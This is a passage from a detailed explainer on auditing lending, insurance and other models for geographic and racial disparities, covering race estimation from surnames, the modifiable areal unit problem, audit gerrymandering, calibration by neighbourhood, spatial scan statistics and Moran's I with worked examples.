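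Dasanaike and Imai handle unlisted surnames with a neural network that estimates race from the spelling of the full name. Among North Carolina voters with such surnames, it cut the average error in a tract's estimated Black share from 10.0 percentage points to 5.3. Among all voters, the error fell only from 7.9 to 7.5. Dasanaike and Imai also argue that missing surnames largely explain the link between errors and neighbourhood income. But their evidence excludes people with listed surnames, such as Brown and Johnson, so the problem that Argyle and Barber found among Black voters in rich areas probably remains.

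The formula also assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and area are unrelated. But relatives often live near each other, and Vietnamese and Korean Americans, whom the census puts in one racial category, have different surnames and tend to live in different places.

### How wrong labels change the measured gap

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why audits that estimate race can overstate or understate disparities. Suppose 100 people apply for loans in each of two areas. The richer area has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer area has the reverse. An auditor who knows only their addresses can label everyone with the area's larger group, or she can count each person in the richer area as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B, and the reverse in the poorer area. The first two policies in the table are Chen and colleagues' examples,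 and the third is a variant. Gaps are in percentage points in favour of group A.

| Lending policy | Actual gap | Gap with whole labels | Gap with fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the richer area and nobody in the poorer one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Richer area: approve 70% of A and 80% of B. Poorer area: 20% and 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Richer area: approve 80% of A and 60% of B. Poorer area: 40% and 20% | 36 | 48 | 19 |

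Whole labels overstate the gap in all three cases, because they count the approved members of B as A and the refused members of A as B. Fractions measure the gap exactly in the first case, where neighbours get the same treatment. In the third case, where the lender treats B worse than A in the same area, fractions capture only about half of the gap. An auditor using fractions therefore does worst at measuring the kind of discrimination that the law most clearly forbids. Adding surnames helps, because neighbours then get different fractions, but doesn't solve the problem.

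Two tests on data with known race fit this pattern. In the North Carolina insurance data, where the quote depends on the ZIP code and not on the individual's race, whole labels overstated the Black–white gap as $3.42 a month, compared with $2.66 using reported race (neither figure has controls). McCartan and colleagues studied North Carolina party registration, which differs greatly between Black and white neighbours. The fractional method estimated the gap in Democratic registration at 24.1 points, but the actual gap was 54.6.

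McCartan and colleagues propose a correction that compares neighbours with different surnames. Suppose that in one area a lender approves 66% of applicants whose names and address imply a 20% chance of being Black, and 54% of those with an 80% chance. Extending the line through these two points gives approval rates of 70% for people who are certainly not Black and 50% for people who certainly are, a gap of 20 points. On the voter data their full method gave 48.5 points, much closer to the truth. The method assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place, which would be false if loan officers reacted to the names themselves.

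According to Chen and colleagues, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a large car-loan company. Critics argued that the method exaggerated the disparity, and Republican congressional staff called it "junk science" in a report. Whether the estimate was too high depends partly on whether Black and white borrowers from the same neighbourhood paid different prices, which is hard to establish when nobody recorded their race. In small-business lending, research cited by *STRATA* (2025) found that errors in estimated race biased the measured approval gap by up to 43%.

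### Mortgage records and other data

American mortgage lending is the main exception to this lack of data. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 requires lenders to report and publish information on individual mortgage applications, including the applicant's race and ethnicity, the census tract, and whether the lender approved the loan. An auditor can therefore compare Black and white applicants in the same tract, which avoids the ecological fallacy. Auditors can also use the records to test methods that estimate race. Chen and colleagues hid the race field, estimated race from location alone, and compared the resulting approval gap with the true one. Assigning each applicant a single race generally overstated the gap, by an amount that varied greatly with the level of certainty required to assign it. Counting each applicant as a fraction of each race, according to the estimated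 probabilities, tended to understate the gap.

The public version of the mortgage records omits credit scores, so a difference in refusals between two groups with similar incomes and debts may reflect information that only the lender and its regulators can see. Chernin, Oka and Oswald (2025), in *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending*, ask whether the records give a complete picture. Like insurance quotes, the records also leave out people whom a company discouraged from applying.

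Outside the mortgage market, a lender that does record race has to test itself for discrimination. The Dodd-Frank Act extended disclosure to small-business loans, but a final rule the CFPB published on 1 May 2026 narrowed the requirement. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*, a lender now has to report only if it makes at least 1,000 such loans a year, up from 100. The revenue limit for a small business fell from $5 million to $1 million.

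There is some evidence that legal scrutiny changes lenders' decisions. *Enforcing Fair Lending* (Maury, Suher and Zhang, 2026) studied American fair-lending cases from 1991 to 2023. After settling claims of discrimination against Black borrowers, lenders refused significantly fewer Black applicants, which offset the earlier disparity between these lenders and their competitors. Other banks in the same city also appear to have changed their decisions.

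### What lenders test for themselves

Lenders can test their own models, but outsiders seldom learn the results because fair-lending supervision is confidential. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about this testing. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the fair-lending laws described a dedicated team and a formal procedure. By contrast, an interviewee familiar with insurance had not seen regular testing in that industry.

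A typical lender first grades a model by how directly it affects customers. Staff then check each input, and some firms sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists and ban the red ones. If the model approves or prices loans, the lender also compares outcomes between groups. One common measure is the adverse impact ratio, the ratio of approval rates used in the 80% rule. Lenders usually estimate race with BISG, the industry standard, so their internal tests have the same geographic errors as outside ones.

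If the gap is too large, the lender looks for a model that performs about as well with less disparity. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and refitting. This works poorly when inputs overlap, as the school and the address did. A few firms train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those within 1 or 2% of the best performance. One engineer remarked on how widely practices differ.

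According to the interviews, many firms bar the people who build a model from seeing customers' estimated race or even the test results, because they fear being accused of using race in lending decisions. One engineer said modellers were told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. Business managers, not the fair-lending team, decide whether to adopt the fairer version, and some accept no loss of performance. Two interviewees thought this refusal inconsistent, since firms let a model's accuracy fall by a few per cent before retraining it. Some banks consider a disparity justified if each group's predicted default rate matches its past rate. One lawyer's firm often skipped the tests for conventional credit models because it expected to be able to defend those models.

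The sample included no small lenders or state regulators. People describing their own compliance work also have reason to make it sound thorough, so their complaints are more credible than their reassurances.

The interviewees said they did this work mainly because of regular examinations by federal regulators, and much less because of lawsuits. Those examinations have since weakened. The CFPB has removed disparate impact from its lending regulation, although courts have consistently read the underlying statute as covering it. According to the compliance company Ncontracts (2026), two of the main bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, have dropped disparate impact from their examinations. The Office of the Comptroller still screens mortgage records for signs of intentional discrimination. A model that unintentionally disadvantages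 a neighbourhood through apparently neutral inputs could now pass such an examination.

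## Why does the answer depend on how the map is drawn?

An auditor who compares areas first has to divide the map into them, and how she divides it can reverse the result. Xie, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness by "Where"*, illustrate this with a model that is always right in the left half of a map and always wrong in the right half. If the auditor divides the map with a vertical line down the middle, the model's accuracy is 100% on one side and 0% on the other. If she uses a horizontal line, accuracy is 50% on both sides and the model looks fair.

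This is an instance of the modifiable areal unit problem (MAUP). According to *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (Wong, 2004), Gehlke and Biehl noticed part of the problem in 1934, and Openshaw and Taylor named it in 1979 after testing how much correlations change when boundaries change. The problem affects simple averages as well as regressions, so it also applies to the previous section's comparisons of areas by their make-up.

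### Scale and boundaries

The size of the areas and the position of their boundaries can each change a result. Lettich and colleagues show both effects with 52 people, of whom 28 (54%) get an unfavourable prediction. In one small cluster, 90% do. If an auditor cuts the map into two strips, the strip containing the cluster has 57% unfavourable predictions, which is close to the overall rate, so the disparity is hidden. If she cuts each strip in half lengthwise, one of the four new strips largely isolates the cluster and the disparity appears. This is a scale effect, because the smaller areas fit inside the larger ones. Four strips running in the other direction hide the cluster again, which is a zoning effect because only the boundaries differ.

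Wong's figures for Washington, D.C., come from the 2000 census.

| Areas | Number | Average non-white share | Average share aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 1 | 69.2% | 12.2% |
| Census tracts | 188 | 72.4% | 12.0% |
| Block groups | 433 | 71.8% | 13.1% |
| ZIP codes | 27 | 56.1% | 11.5% |

The averages presumably differ from the city's own figure because they count every area equally, regardless of population. The gap between tracts and block groups is a pure scale effect. Wong treats the ZIP code figures as an example of the zoning effect, but there are seven times as many tracts as ZIP codes, so scale must contribute too.

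Merging areas also smooths out differences between neighbouring areas, so correlations tend to rise. In Washington, the correlation between an area's numbers of white and elderly residents was 0.28 for block groups and 0.32 for tracts. An auditor could therefore find a closer link between race and insurance prices by ZIP code than by tract, even with the same price and census data.

Wong reports that some scholars don't see this as a problem, because different processes operate at different scales. For an audit, their argument is persuasive when the company works with fixed areas. If an insurer sets one price per ZIP code, a result by ZIP code has a clear meaning. But a credit model with dozens of inputs, some of which vary from street to street, has no natural geographic unit.

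### Choosing boundaries to hide a disparity

Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) warn in *Auditing for Spatial Fairness* that someone could gerrymander an audit by choosing areas in which the outcomes look equal, much as politicians draw electoral districts to favour their own party. The easiest way is to merge a badly treated area with its neighbours. Suppose a lender approves 20% of the 100 applicants in one district and 65% of applicants everywhere else. If the auditor's map joins that district to surrounding areas with 900 applicants, the merged area has an approval rate of 60.5%, and the gap with the rest of the map shrinks from 45 percentage points to 4.5.

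A company that knows which areas the auditor will use can change its model instead of the map. For example, a hypothetical lender has 100 applicants in each quarter of a city.

| Approval rate | North-west | North-east | South-west | South-east | North and south | West and east |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 50%, 50% | 60%, 40% |
| New model | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |

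An auditor who compares halves of the city, split in either direction, will conclude that the new model is fairer, but one who compares quarters will see that it is much less fair.

He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sailing in the Location-Based Fairness-Bias Sphere*, showed that models can be trained to keep accuracy even across the areas of some partitionings while making it uneven across a grid of four rows and four columns. Their models identified crops in satellite images of California and oil palm plantations in images of Indonesia. At each step, the method trained the model only where both aims required accuracy to move in the same direction. Overall accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Leaving a single area's data out of the training was enough to harm the model's predictions there. The team could also control the type of error by changing the training labels. In one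 part of Indonesia, this produced a map that showed much of the plantation as forest.

The manipulation became harder as the number of partitionings that had to look fair rose from one to four. In some tests with two or more partitionings, the target grid was less biased than under ordinary training. He et al. conclude that checking only a few partitionings may not reveal hidden bias. Saxena et al. similarly want researchers to report how their fairness measures vary across several plausible sets of areas.

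Jafta and colleagues propose that a regulator fix the spatial scale before seeing any outcomes, because an auditor who chose it later could tune it to produce any verdict. A company that learned which areas would be used could still train its model to pass on them, so the regulator would also need to keep the choice secret or use many sets of areas.

### Averaging over many partitionings

Xie and colleagues' remedy is to score the model on many partitionings and average the results. Sacharidis and colleagues call this measure MeanVar, short for mean variance. For one partitioning with k areas, the variance is

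V = (1/k) × Σ (m(p) − m̄)²,

where m(p) is the model's accuracy in area p and m̄ is the average of m(p) over the k areas. MeanVar is the average of V over all the partitionings, and a lower value should mean a fairer model. An auditor can also use the local positive rate in place of accuracy.

In their experiments, Xie and colleagues used all 24 grids with up to five rows and five columns, excluding the undivided map. On the map where the model is right on the left and wrong on the right, the four grids made only of horizontal strips have a variance of zero. The other 20 have variances between 0.17 and 0.25, so MeanVar, the average over all 24 grids, is 0.18, not far below the maximum of 0.25. The four misleading grids lower this average but no longer hide the disparity.

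The team also used the idea to train a fairer model. Before each pass through the data, the program randomly picks one way of dividing the map and checks accuracy in each area. It then trains harder on areas that score below an ordinary model's average and skips the rest. The team tested this on crop maps of about 6,700 square kilometres of California's Central Valley, measuring accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed crops and false identifications. Over the 24 grids, the average gap between an area's score and the overall score fell from 0.057 to 0.046, while overall accuracy barely changed (0.572 before, 0.573 after). Training the model to be fair on just one grid of four strips barely helped, leaving an average gap of 0.056 to 0.057.

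Neither the training method nor the measure was tested on decisions about people, and crop maps are an easier case. Satellite images cover the land evenly, so areas of equal size contain about the same number of data points, whereas loan applicants cluster in cities. The correct answer is also available everywhere from a government crop map, but nobody knows whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid. Lettich and colleagues raise both objections. Using the positive rate avoids the need for correct answers, but not the problem of uneven data.

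### Fair data with a worse score

Sacharidis and colleagues tested MeanVar on two artificial data sets, one fair and one unfair, each with 10,000 outcomes, half of them positive. They computed the score over 100 grids with 10 to 40 divisions in each direction.

| | Fair by design | Unfair by design |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | Those of real mortgage applications in Florida | Spread evenly over a rectangle |
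| Chance of a positive outcome | 50% everywhere | About 67% in the left half, 33% in the right |
| MeanVar (lower should mean fairer) | 0.0522 | 0.0431 |

The fair data got the worse score because many of the cells in Florida contain very few people. If everyone has the same chance ρ of a positive outcome, the observed rate in a cell of n people still varies by chance, with variance

ρ × (1 − ρ) ÷ n.

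For ρ = 0.5, this is 0.0025 in a cell of 100 people but 0.05 in a cell of five. The fair data's score of 0.0522 is therefore entirely noise, about as much as we would expect if every cell held five people. In the unfair data, the real difference between the halves contributes (1/6)², or about 0.028, to the score. The other 0.015 is noise, which is lower because people are spread evenly, with roughly 16 in a typical cell.

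Sacharidis and colleagues acknowledge that this counterexample uses MeanVar under conditions Xie and colleagues did not design it for. Weighting each cell by its population would reduce the noise from sparse cells, and MeanVar would then probably rank these two data sets correctly. But the auditor would still not know how high a score could arise by chance, so she would have no cut-off between fair and unfair.

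Sparse cells also mislead an auditor who wants to know where the problem is. Sacharidis and colleagues took 206,418 mortgage applications that Bank of America decided in 2021, of which it approved 62%, and laid a grid of 100 by 50 cells over the United States. The 50 cells that added most to MeanVar were all sparse and contained only refusals. The largest, in Iowa, had five applications. If every applicant had a 38% chance of refusal, about one in 126 cells with five applications would contain only refusals, so a grid with thousands of cells could easily contain a few such cells by chance. The team's alternative, a spatial scan statistic, accounts for the number of people in each area.

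### Calibration by neighbourhood

The choice of areas affects calibration too. Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi (2023), in *Fair Spatial Indexing*, measure it with the expected neighbourhood calibration error:

ENCE = Σ (nᵢ ÷ N) × |oᵢ − eᵢ|.

Here nᵢ is the number of people in area i, N is the total, oᵢ is the share of the area's people whose true outcome is positive, and eᵢ is their average score. The measure is the average gap between predicted and actual rates, weighted by population.

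In the earlier example of Hill and Vale, the model that gives everyone a score of 0.58 has an overall error of zero. But it predicts 58 repayers in each neighbourhood, which is 16 too few in Hill and 16 too many in Vale, so its ENCE is 0.16.

Shaham and colleagues prove that ENCE can never be lower than the model's overall calibration error, meaning the gap between the average score and the average outcome for everyone. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the overall figure. ENCE takes the absolute value in each area first, so they can't cancel:

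|e₁ + e₂ + … | ≤ |e₁| + |e₂| + … ,

where each e is an area's expected number of positive outcomes minus the actual number.

The same inequality shows that subdividing areas can never lower ENCE if the model stays the same. Suppose the auditor splits Hill into two halves of 50 applicants, with 48 repayers in one and 26 in the other. The model expects 29 repayers in each, so its prediction is 19 too low in one half and 3 too high in the other. Hill's total error rises from 16 to 22, and ENCE rises from 0.16 to 0.19. If the predictions had been too low in both halves, ENCE would have stayed the same.

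A company can therefore improve its ENCE by reporting on larger areas, and figures from two audits are comparable only if both use the same areas. Very small areas have the opposite effect and can make accurate scores look bad. In the same example, scores of 90% and 10% based on income and debts were accurate in both neighbourhoods. If each applicant were treated as a separate area, the ENCE of those scores would be about 0.18, because an individual either repays or doesn't. That is worse than the 0.16 that the useless model gets with two areas.

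A low ENCE, like good calibration in general, doesn't guarantee good decisions. The earlier model that scored everyone at their neighbourhood's average, and so refused everyone from Vale, has an ENCE of zero.

### Redrawing the areas

Shaham and colleagues tested their method on 1,153 high-school records from Los Angeles and 966 from Houston. Their models predicted whether a school's average score on the ACT, a college entrance exam, reached 22. On test data, the ratio of predicted to actual positive rates was 1.033 in Los Angeles and 0.958 in Houston, close to the ideal of 1. But many of the ten most populous ZIP codes had severe calibration errors. Some of these errors may be due to chance, since a ZIP code has few high schools.

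Their remedy changes the areas that the model receives as an input. An ordinary KD-tree, a standard way of dividing up spatial data, cuts a map in two at the median point, then cuts each part in two, alternating between the two directions. The fair KD-tree works in three steps:

1. Train a model using a fine grid of locations, and record its scores.
2. Cut the map repeatedly, each time choosing the line that minimises

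   z = | n_L × |o_L − e_L| − n_R × |o_R − e_R| |,

   where L and R are the two sides of the cut.
3. Replace each school's grid cell with its new area, and train the model again.

The rule picks the cut that comes closest to giving both sides total errors of the same size. This makes sense if the model's scores are too low, or too high, for the region as a whole, because an even split then tends to leave errors in the same direction on both sides, and the cut adds nothing to ENCE. But if the errors in a region cancel exactly, the two sides of any cut have equal and opposite errors, so z is zero for every cut. The rule then rates a cut that exposes a large error the same as one that exposes none. This matters because lenders and insurers usually make sure their models are right on average.

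In both cities, the fair KD-tree had a much lower ENCE than an ordinary KD-tree, ZIP codes or a standard reweighting method, and its accuracy followed a similar pattern to theirs. A version that retrains the model after every level of cuts lowered ENCE further, but took 189 seconds instead of 102 for a tree with ten levels. Another version, which handles two prediction tasks at once, lowered ENCE for both exam results and family employment.

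The advantage grew as the areas became smaller, but ten levels of cuts can produce 1,024 areas, almost as many as there are schools in the Los Angeles data. At that point, ENCE mostly measures how well the model predicts individual schools. The experiments also include no results by race or income, so they don't show whether the new areas help the groups for which location is often a proxy. Saxena and colleagues criticize spatial fairness research generally for the same omission.

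The comparison also appears to score each method on the areas it drew itself. An auditor would normally suspect gerrymandering if areas were chosen to make the measured error small, though here the aim is a better model. Scoring every model on the same areas, drawn by none of the methods, would show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the map.

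## How does an audit find the areas that are affected?

An average over many grids, like a calibration error, gives one number for the whole map. A regulator also needs to know which neighbourhoods to investigate, and whether chance alone could have produced the differences. The main tool for this is the spatial scan statistic, a test that searches many candidate areas for the one whose outcomes differ most from the rest, and accounts for the size of that search when judging significance. The method comes from the study of disease. *Spatial disease clusters* (Kulldorff and Nagarwalla, 1995) applied an early version to leukaemia cases in upstate New York, and could detect clusters of any size, regardless of administrative borders. Sacharidis and colleagues adapted Kulldorff's 1997 version, which handles yes-or-no outcomes, to the decisions of models.

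### The scan test

Suppose a lender has decided on N applications and approved P of them. A candidate area R contains n of the applicants, of whom the lender approved p. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the lender is spatially fair, so every applicant has the same chance ρ of approval. The alternative, H₁, is that the chance is a inside the area and b outside it. The likelihood of each hypothesis is the probability it gives to the decisions that the lender actually made:

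L₀ = ρ^P × (1 − ρ)^(N − P)

L₁(R) = a^p × (1 − a)^(n − p) × b^(P − p) × (1 − b)^(N − n − P + p).

Each likelihood is greatest when the unknown chances equal the observed shares, so ρ = P/N, a = p/n and b = (P − p)/(N − n). With these values, the log-likelihood ratio for the area is

LLR(R) = ln L₁(R) − ln L₀.

The ratio is zero when the approval rates inside and outside the area are equal. It grows with the gap between them and with the number of people in the area.

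For example, suppose the lender approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and only 40 of the 100 who live in one area. Outside that area it approved 560 of 900, or 62.2%. Then

LLR = (40 ln 0.4 + 60 ln 0.6 + 560 ln 0.622 + 340 ln 0.378) − (600 ln 0.6 + 400 ln 0.4) = −664.0 + 673.0 = 9.0.

The table compares this area with four other candidates on the same map.

| Candidate area | Approved inside | Rate inside | Rate outside | Log-likelihood ratio |
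|---|---|---|---|---|
| The area of 100 people | 40 | 40% | 62.2% | 9.0 |
| Five people elsewhere | 0 | 0% | 60.3% | 4.6 |
| Ten people elsewhere | 0 | 0% | 60.6% | 9.2 |
| The area plus 100 neighbours with ordinary results | 102 | 51% | 62.3% | 4.2 |
| Half of the area | 20 | 40% | 61.1% | 4.3 |

Five refusals out of five look worse than 40 approvals in 100, but they are much weaker evidence. A fair lender that approves 60% of applicants would refuse all five about 1% of the time, so a few such groups can easily arise by chance, as with the cell in Iowa. The same lender would approve 40 or fewer of 100 applicants about once in 24,000 times. It would take ten refusals and no approvals to match that evidence.

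A positive ratio does not by itself show that an area is affected, because H₁ can always fit the data at least as well as H₀ by setting a and b to the same value. Searching more areas also makes a high ratio more likely to turn up by chance. For one area chosen in advance, chance would produce a ratio of 4.2 or more about four times in 1,000, but an auditor who searched 50 unrelated areas would find at least one that high nearly a fifth of the time.

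The scan deals with this by putting simulated maps through the same search:

1. Find the largest ratio among all the candidate areas on the real map.
2. Keep every applicant in place, but redraw each decision at random with the overall approval rate. Search all the candidate areas again and record the largest ratio.
3. Repeat step 2 many times. If the real map's ratio ranks k-th highest among w maps, including itself, the p-value is k/w.

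If an auditor simulates 999 fair maps and four of them have a higher maximum than the real one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A small p-value means that a fair lender would rarely produce such a large difference anywhere on the map, so the auditor should reject fairness. Sacharidis and colleagues state this rule backwards in their paper and slides, declaring an algorithm fair when the p-value is below the chosen level, but they apply it correctly in their experiments.

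The simulated maximums also give a cut-off for individual areas. Any area whose ratio exceeds it counts as significant, and the auditor can rank those areas by ratio.

The search can only find areas on its list of candidates, and the evidence is weaker when none of them fits the affected area. In the last two rows of the table, a candidate that includes 100 unaffected neighbours loses more than half of the evidence, and so does one that covers only half of the affected area. Scanning many sizes and positions reduces the modifiable areal unit problem but doesn't remove it. Each extra candidate also makes a high score by chance more likely, which raises the cut-off.

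### Mortgages in the United States and crime in Los Angeles

Sacharidis and colleagues first tested the scan on two artificial data sets, one fair and one unfair. MeanVar, the average variance over many grids, had ranked them in the wrong order. The scan classified both correctly at the 0.005 significance level.

They then scanned the Bank of America mortgage decisions, using the same grid on which MeanVar had picked out tiny groups of refusals. The scan found 59 significant cells, most of them with many applications. The cell with the highest log-likelihood ratio, about 1,000, was in northern California. The bank approved 84% of the almost 8,000 applications there, compared with 62% overall. Any ratio above 9.6 was significant at the 0.005 level.

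For the cell in Iowa with five refusals and no approvals, the paper gives a ratio of 0.96, but its own formula gives about 4.8. The value for a single refusal is 0.96 (−ln 0.383). The conclusion still holds, since 4.8 is only half of what the test requires.

The strongest result on the map is therefore a place where applicants did unusually well. The test detects differences in both directions, so an auditor looking for harm has to pick out the areas with low approval rates afterwards. The ratio also depends on the number of applications, so a small gap can produce a high ratio. With the cut-off at 9.6, a cell with 100 applications is significant only if its approval rate falls about 22 percentage points below the average, while in a cell with 5,000 a gap of only 3 points is enough. Lettich and colleagues treat the size of the gap as a separate question. With a tolerance of five points, for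 example, an auditor would accept approval rates of 60% and 56% but not 60% and 52%, whatever the p-value.

The team also scanned the mortgage data without a grid. They placed squares of 20 sizes, with sides of roughly 10 to 200 kilometres, around each of 100 centres where applications clustered. Of these 2,000 squares, 700 were significant. Many overlapped, so the team went through the centres in turn, kept the best square for each, and was left with 28 that did not overlap. One near Tampa contained 473 applications, and a much larger one around Orlando contained 4,783. It is hardly surprising that approval rates vary across the country, because incomes and debts vary too, and the scan does not account for them.

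In the Los Angeles experiment, Sacharidis and colleagues examined the errors of a random forest they had trained on crime reports from 2010 to 2019 to predict whether an incident was serious. Its inputs included the time, the police precinct, the weapon and the victim's age, sex and descent. To test for equal opportunity, they kept only the 61,266 incidents in the test data that really were serious, of which the model had correctly classified 58%. The scan found five significant cells on a grid of 20 by 20. One, in Hollywood, had almost 3,000 serious incidents, of which the model had correctly classified 51%, and that seven-point shortfall gives a ratio of about 30. If police used such a model to set priorities, victims in Hollywood would be more likely to have a serious crime treated as a minor one.

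### Clustered errors

Geographers have an older way to check whether a model's errors depend on location. Moran's I, which also measured the clustering of insurance premiums in Chicago, compares the value in each area with the values next to it:

I = (m ÷ Σ wᵢⱼ) × Σ wᵢⱼ (eᵢ − ē)(eⱼ − ē) ÷ Σ (eᵢ − ē)².

Here m is the number of areas, eᵢ is the model's average error in area i, and ē is the mean of these errors. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if areas i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, although some analysts use weights that decrease with distance. The result ranges from roughly −1, when neighbours have opposite errors, to +1, when they have similar ones.

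Suppose four areas lie in a row and the model's errors are +2, +2, −2 and −2. There are three pairs of neighbours, each counted in both directions, so the weights add up to 6 and Moran's I = (4/6) × (8/16) ≈ 0.33. If the errors alternate (+2, −2, +2, −2), Moran's I is −1.

The local form of Moran's I is each area's term in the overall sum, which is its deviation from the mean multiplied by the sum of its neighbours' deviations. In the first row, the local terms are 4, 0, 0 and 4. The two end areas are parts of clusters, while the two middle areas get 0 because each has one neighbour of each kind, and these cancel out. An auditor can map the terms to see where the clusters are. To judge significance, Majumdar, Flynn and Mitra (2021) shuffle the values among the areas many times and check how often the shuffled maps produce an I as high as the real one, as described in *Detecting Bias in the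 Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation*.

The most common use is on the errors of a fitted model. In *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026), an ordinary regression left errors with an I of 0.399, and models that allow for links between neighbouring areas reduced it to about −0.04. *Crowd-Sourced Geographies of Income* (2026) describes a model that estimates incomes in São Paulo from the mix of shops and other places on Google Maps. On areas held back for testing, its errors had an I of 0.334, far more than chance would produce. The model also overestimated incomes in the poorest areas and underestimated them in the richest, so an agency that used it to distribute aid would tend to overlook the people who need help most.

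Clustered errors can matter more in a segregated city. *Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction* (2023) found that a model severely underestimated demand in the south of its study area, where more residents were poor or African-American. Moran's I, which measures spatial clustering, was 0.477 for the model's errors. Training the model to reduce the racial gap lowered it to 0.284, and training to reduce the income gap lowered it to 0.39. *NORA* (2026), a paper about an AI research agent, includes a theorem that bounds a model's disparate impact. The bound depends on the Moran's I of the errors multiplied by a measure of how clustered the protected group is.

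*GeOT* (2024) points out that the size of the errors doesn't affect Moran's I, so errors of ±20 in the four areas would give the same 0.33 as errors of ±2. Because the formula subtracts the mean, it also ignores an error that is the same everywhere. A single badly treated district among well-treated ones lowers I, whereas a scan would probably find it. Moran's I also needs a fixed set of areas, so the analyst still has to decide how to draw them, and it gives an area with five applicants as much weight as one with 5,000 unless the analyst adjusts for this.

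Clustering also creates false alarms in ordinary comparisons between groups. Majumdar and colleagues illustrate this with a small map of high-income and low-income tiles. A company picks six tiles for a service, and an auditor calls the choice biased if one kind of tile is more than 1.2 times as likely to be picked as the other. The auditor finds bias 61% of the time if the company picks at random, and every time if it has to pick a two-by-three block, because every such block contains twice as many tiles of one kind as of the other. Phone masts and bike stations often have to form a compact network, so their locations will tend to look biased too.

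Majumdar and colleagues looked for the same effect in Chicago's bike-share scheme. Across census tracts, the number of stations was significantly correlated with both the Black share of residents (p = 0.007) and median income. The team then removed the part of each variable that broad spatial patterns could explain. After that, the number of stations was no longer significantly correlated with race (p = 0.27 or 0.35, depending on how the team chose the patterns) or income. They concluded that spatial autocorrelation fully accounts for the original association.

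That conclusion is too strong, because in a city as segregated as Chicago, race follows a broad spatial pattern, and the filter removes much of what the auditor wants to examine. It doesn't remove everything, since race and income were still correlated with each other after filtering. But finding no link in what remains doesn't show that Black neighbourhoods got their share of stations. Jafta and colleagues warn that a test that treats any spatial pattern as legitimate will miss the disparity it is supposed to detect.

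### Irregular areas and groups of people

A scan over squares or circles will fit a badly treated area poorly if the area follows a river or a railway line. Testing every possible combination of districts would avoid this problem, but 20 districts already have more than a million combinations. Neill (2012), in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, proved that an exhaustive search is unnecessary for many scoring functions, including Kulldorff's. An auditor looking for high refusal rates can sort the districts from the highest rate to the lowest. The best-scoring combination is always the first district on the list or the first several, so the auditor has only 20 combinations to check.

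Letting the search combine any districts makes a modest disparity in one compact area harder to detect. The best combination on a simulated fair map also scores higher, because it can include districts from all over the city that did badly by chance, and this raises the cut-off. Neill therefore also considers searches limited to places near each other.

Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, use the same idea to search for groups of people instead of areas. Each group is defined by a combination of characteristics, which can include location. One example is men under 25 with a certain type of offence. A group can include more than one value of each characteristic, so four characteristics with five values each give nearly a million possible groups.

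Their test measures calibration. The null hypothesis is that the model's predicted probabilities are right for everyone. The alternative is that, within some group S, the true odds are q times the predicted odds. The score of a group is

score(S) = max over q of [ln q × Σ yᵢ − Σ ln(1 − p̂ᵢ + q × p̂ᵢ)],

where p̂ᵢ is the predicted probability for person i, and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a model gives each of 100 borrowers from one ZIP code a 60% chance of repaying, but only 40 repay. The predicted odds are 1.5 and the observed odds are 0.67, so the best q is 0.44 and the score is 8.1. The 40 in 100 is the same as in the scan example, but here the auditor compares it with what the model predicted for those people, not with the rate outside the area. She therefore needs to know who repaid.

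The search starts with some group and takes one characteristic at a time. It finds the highest-scoring set of values for that characteristic while holding the others fixed, then moves to the next, and stops when the score no longer improves. The search is fast, but it can miss the highest-scoring group overall. To judge significance, Zhang and Neill simulate outcomes from the model's own probabilities and repeat the search on each simulated data set.

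They tested the method on records of 6,172 people scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. After converting the tool's ten risk levels into probabilities, they found that it underestimated reoffending among people with more than five earlier offences (60% predicted, 72% observed) and overestimated it among people with none (38% predicted, 29% observed). After they corrected for this, the model still underestimated reoffending among men under 25 (50% predicted, 60% observed). They found no significant bias by race. The corrected model also overestimated reoffending among women charged with misdemeanours whose risk levels were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 (38% predicted, 21% observed). This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the group had only 202 members, and there is no obvious reason to group those five risk levels.

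Any wide search can turn up odd groups by chance. When Zhang and Neill searched half of each data set and tested the groups they found on the other half, the bias was in the same direction but smaller. Their search picks whichever group looks worst, so the measured bias is usually partly due to chance. The same applies to the worst area on a scanned map, so an auditor who publishes a figure for that area should estimate it again from new data.

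Zhang and Neill's examples did not use location. An auditor could enter the ZIP code as a characteristic, but the method would treat the codes as unordered labels, so it could group ZIP codes at opposite ends of a city as easily as neighbouring ones. That suits an audit of an insurer that prices each ZIP code separately, but it is less useful for finding a single affected district that crosses several ZIP codes. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) extends the approach to other definitions of bias, with the same search shortcut.

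### Bounds on the size of the gap

A scan's p-value doesn't say how badly an area fares. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate limits on the gap for every group at once. For a group G, the disparity is

ε(G) = average result in G − target,

where the result can be an approval or an error, and the target is usually the average for everyone. The method gives a bound for each group such that, with 95% probability, all the bounds are correct together. The auditor can then look through the results, pick the worst group and still trust its bound.

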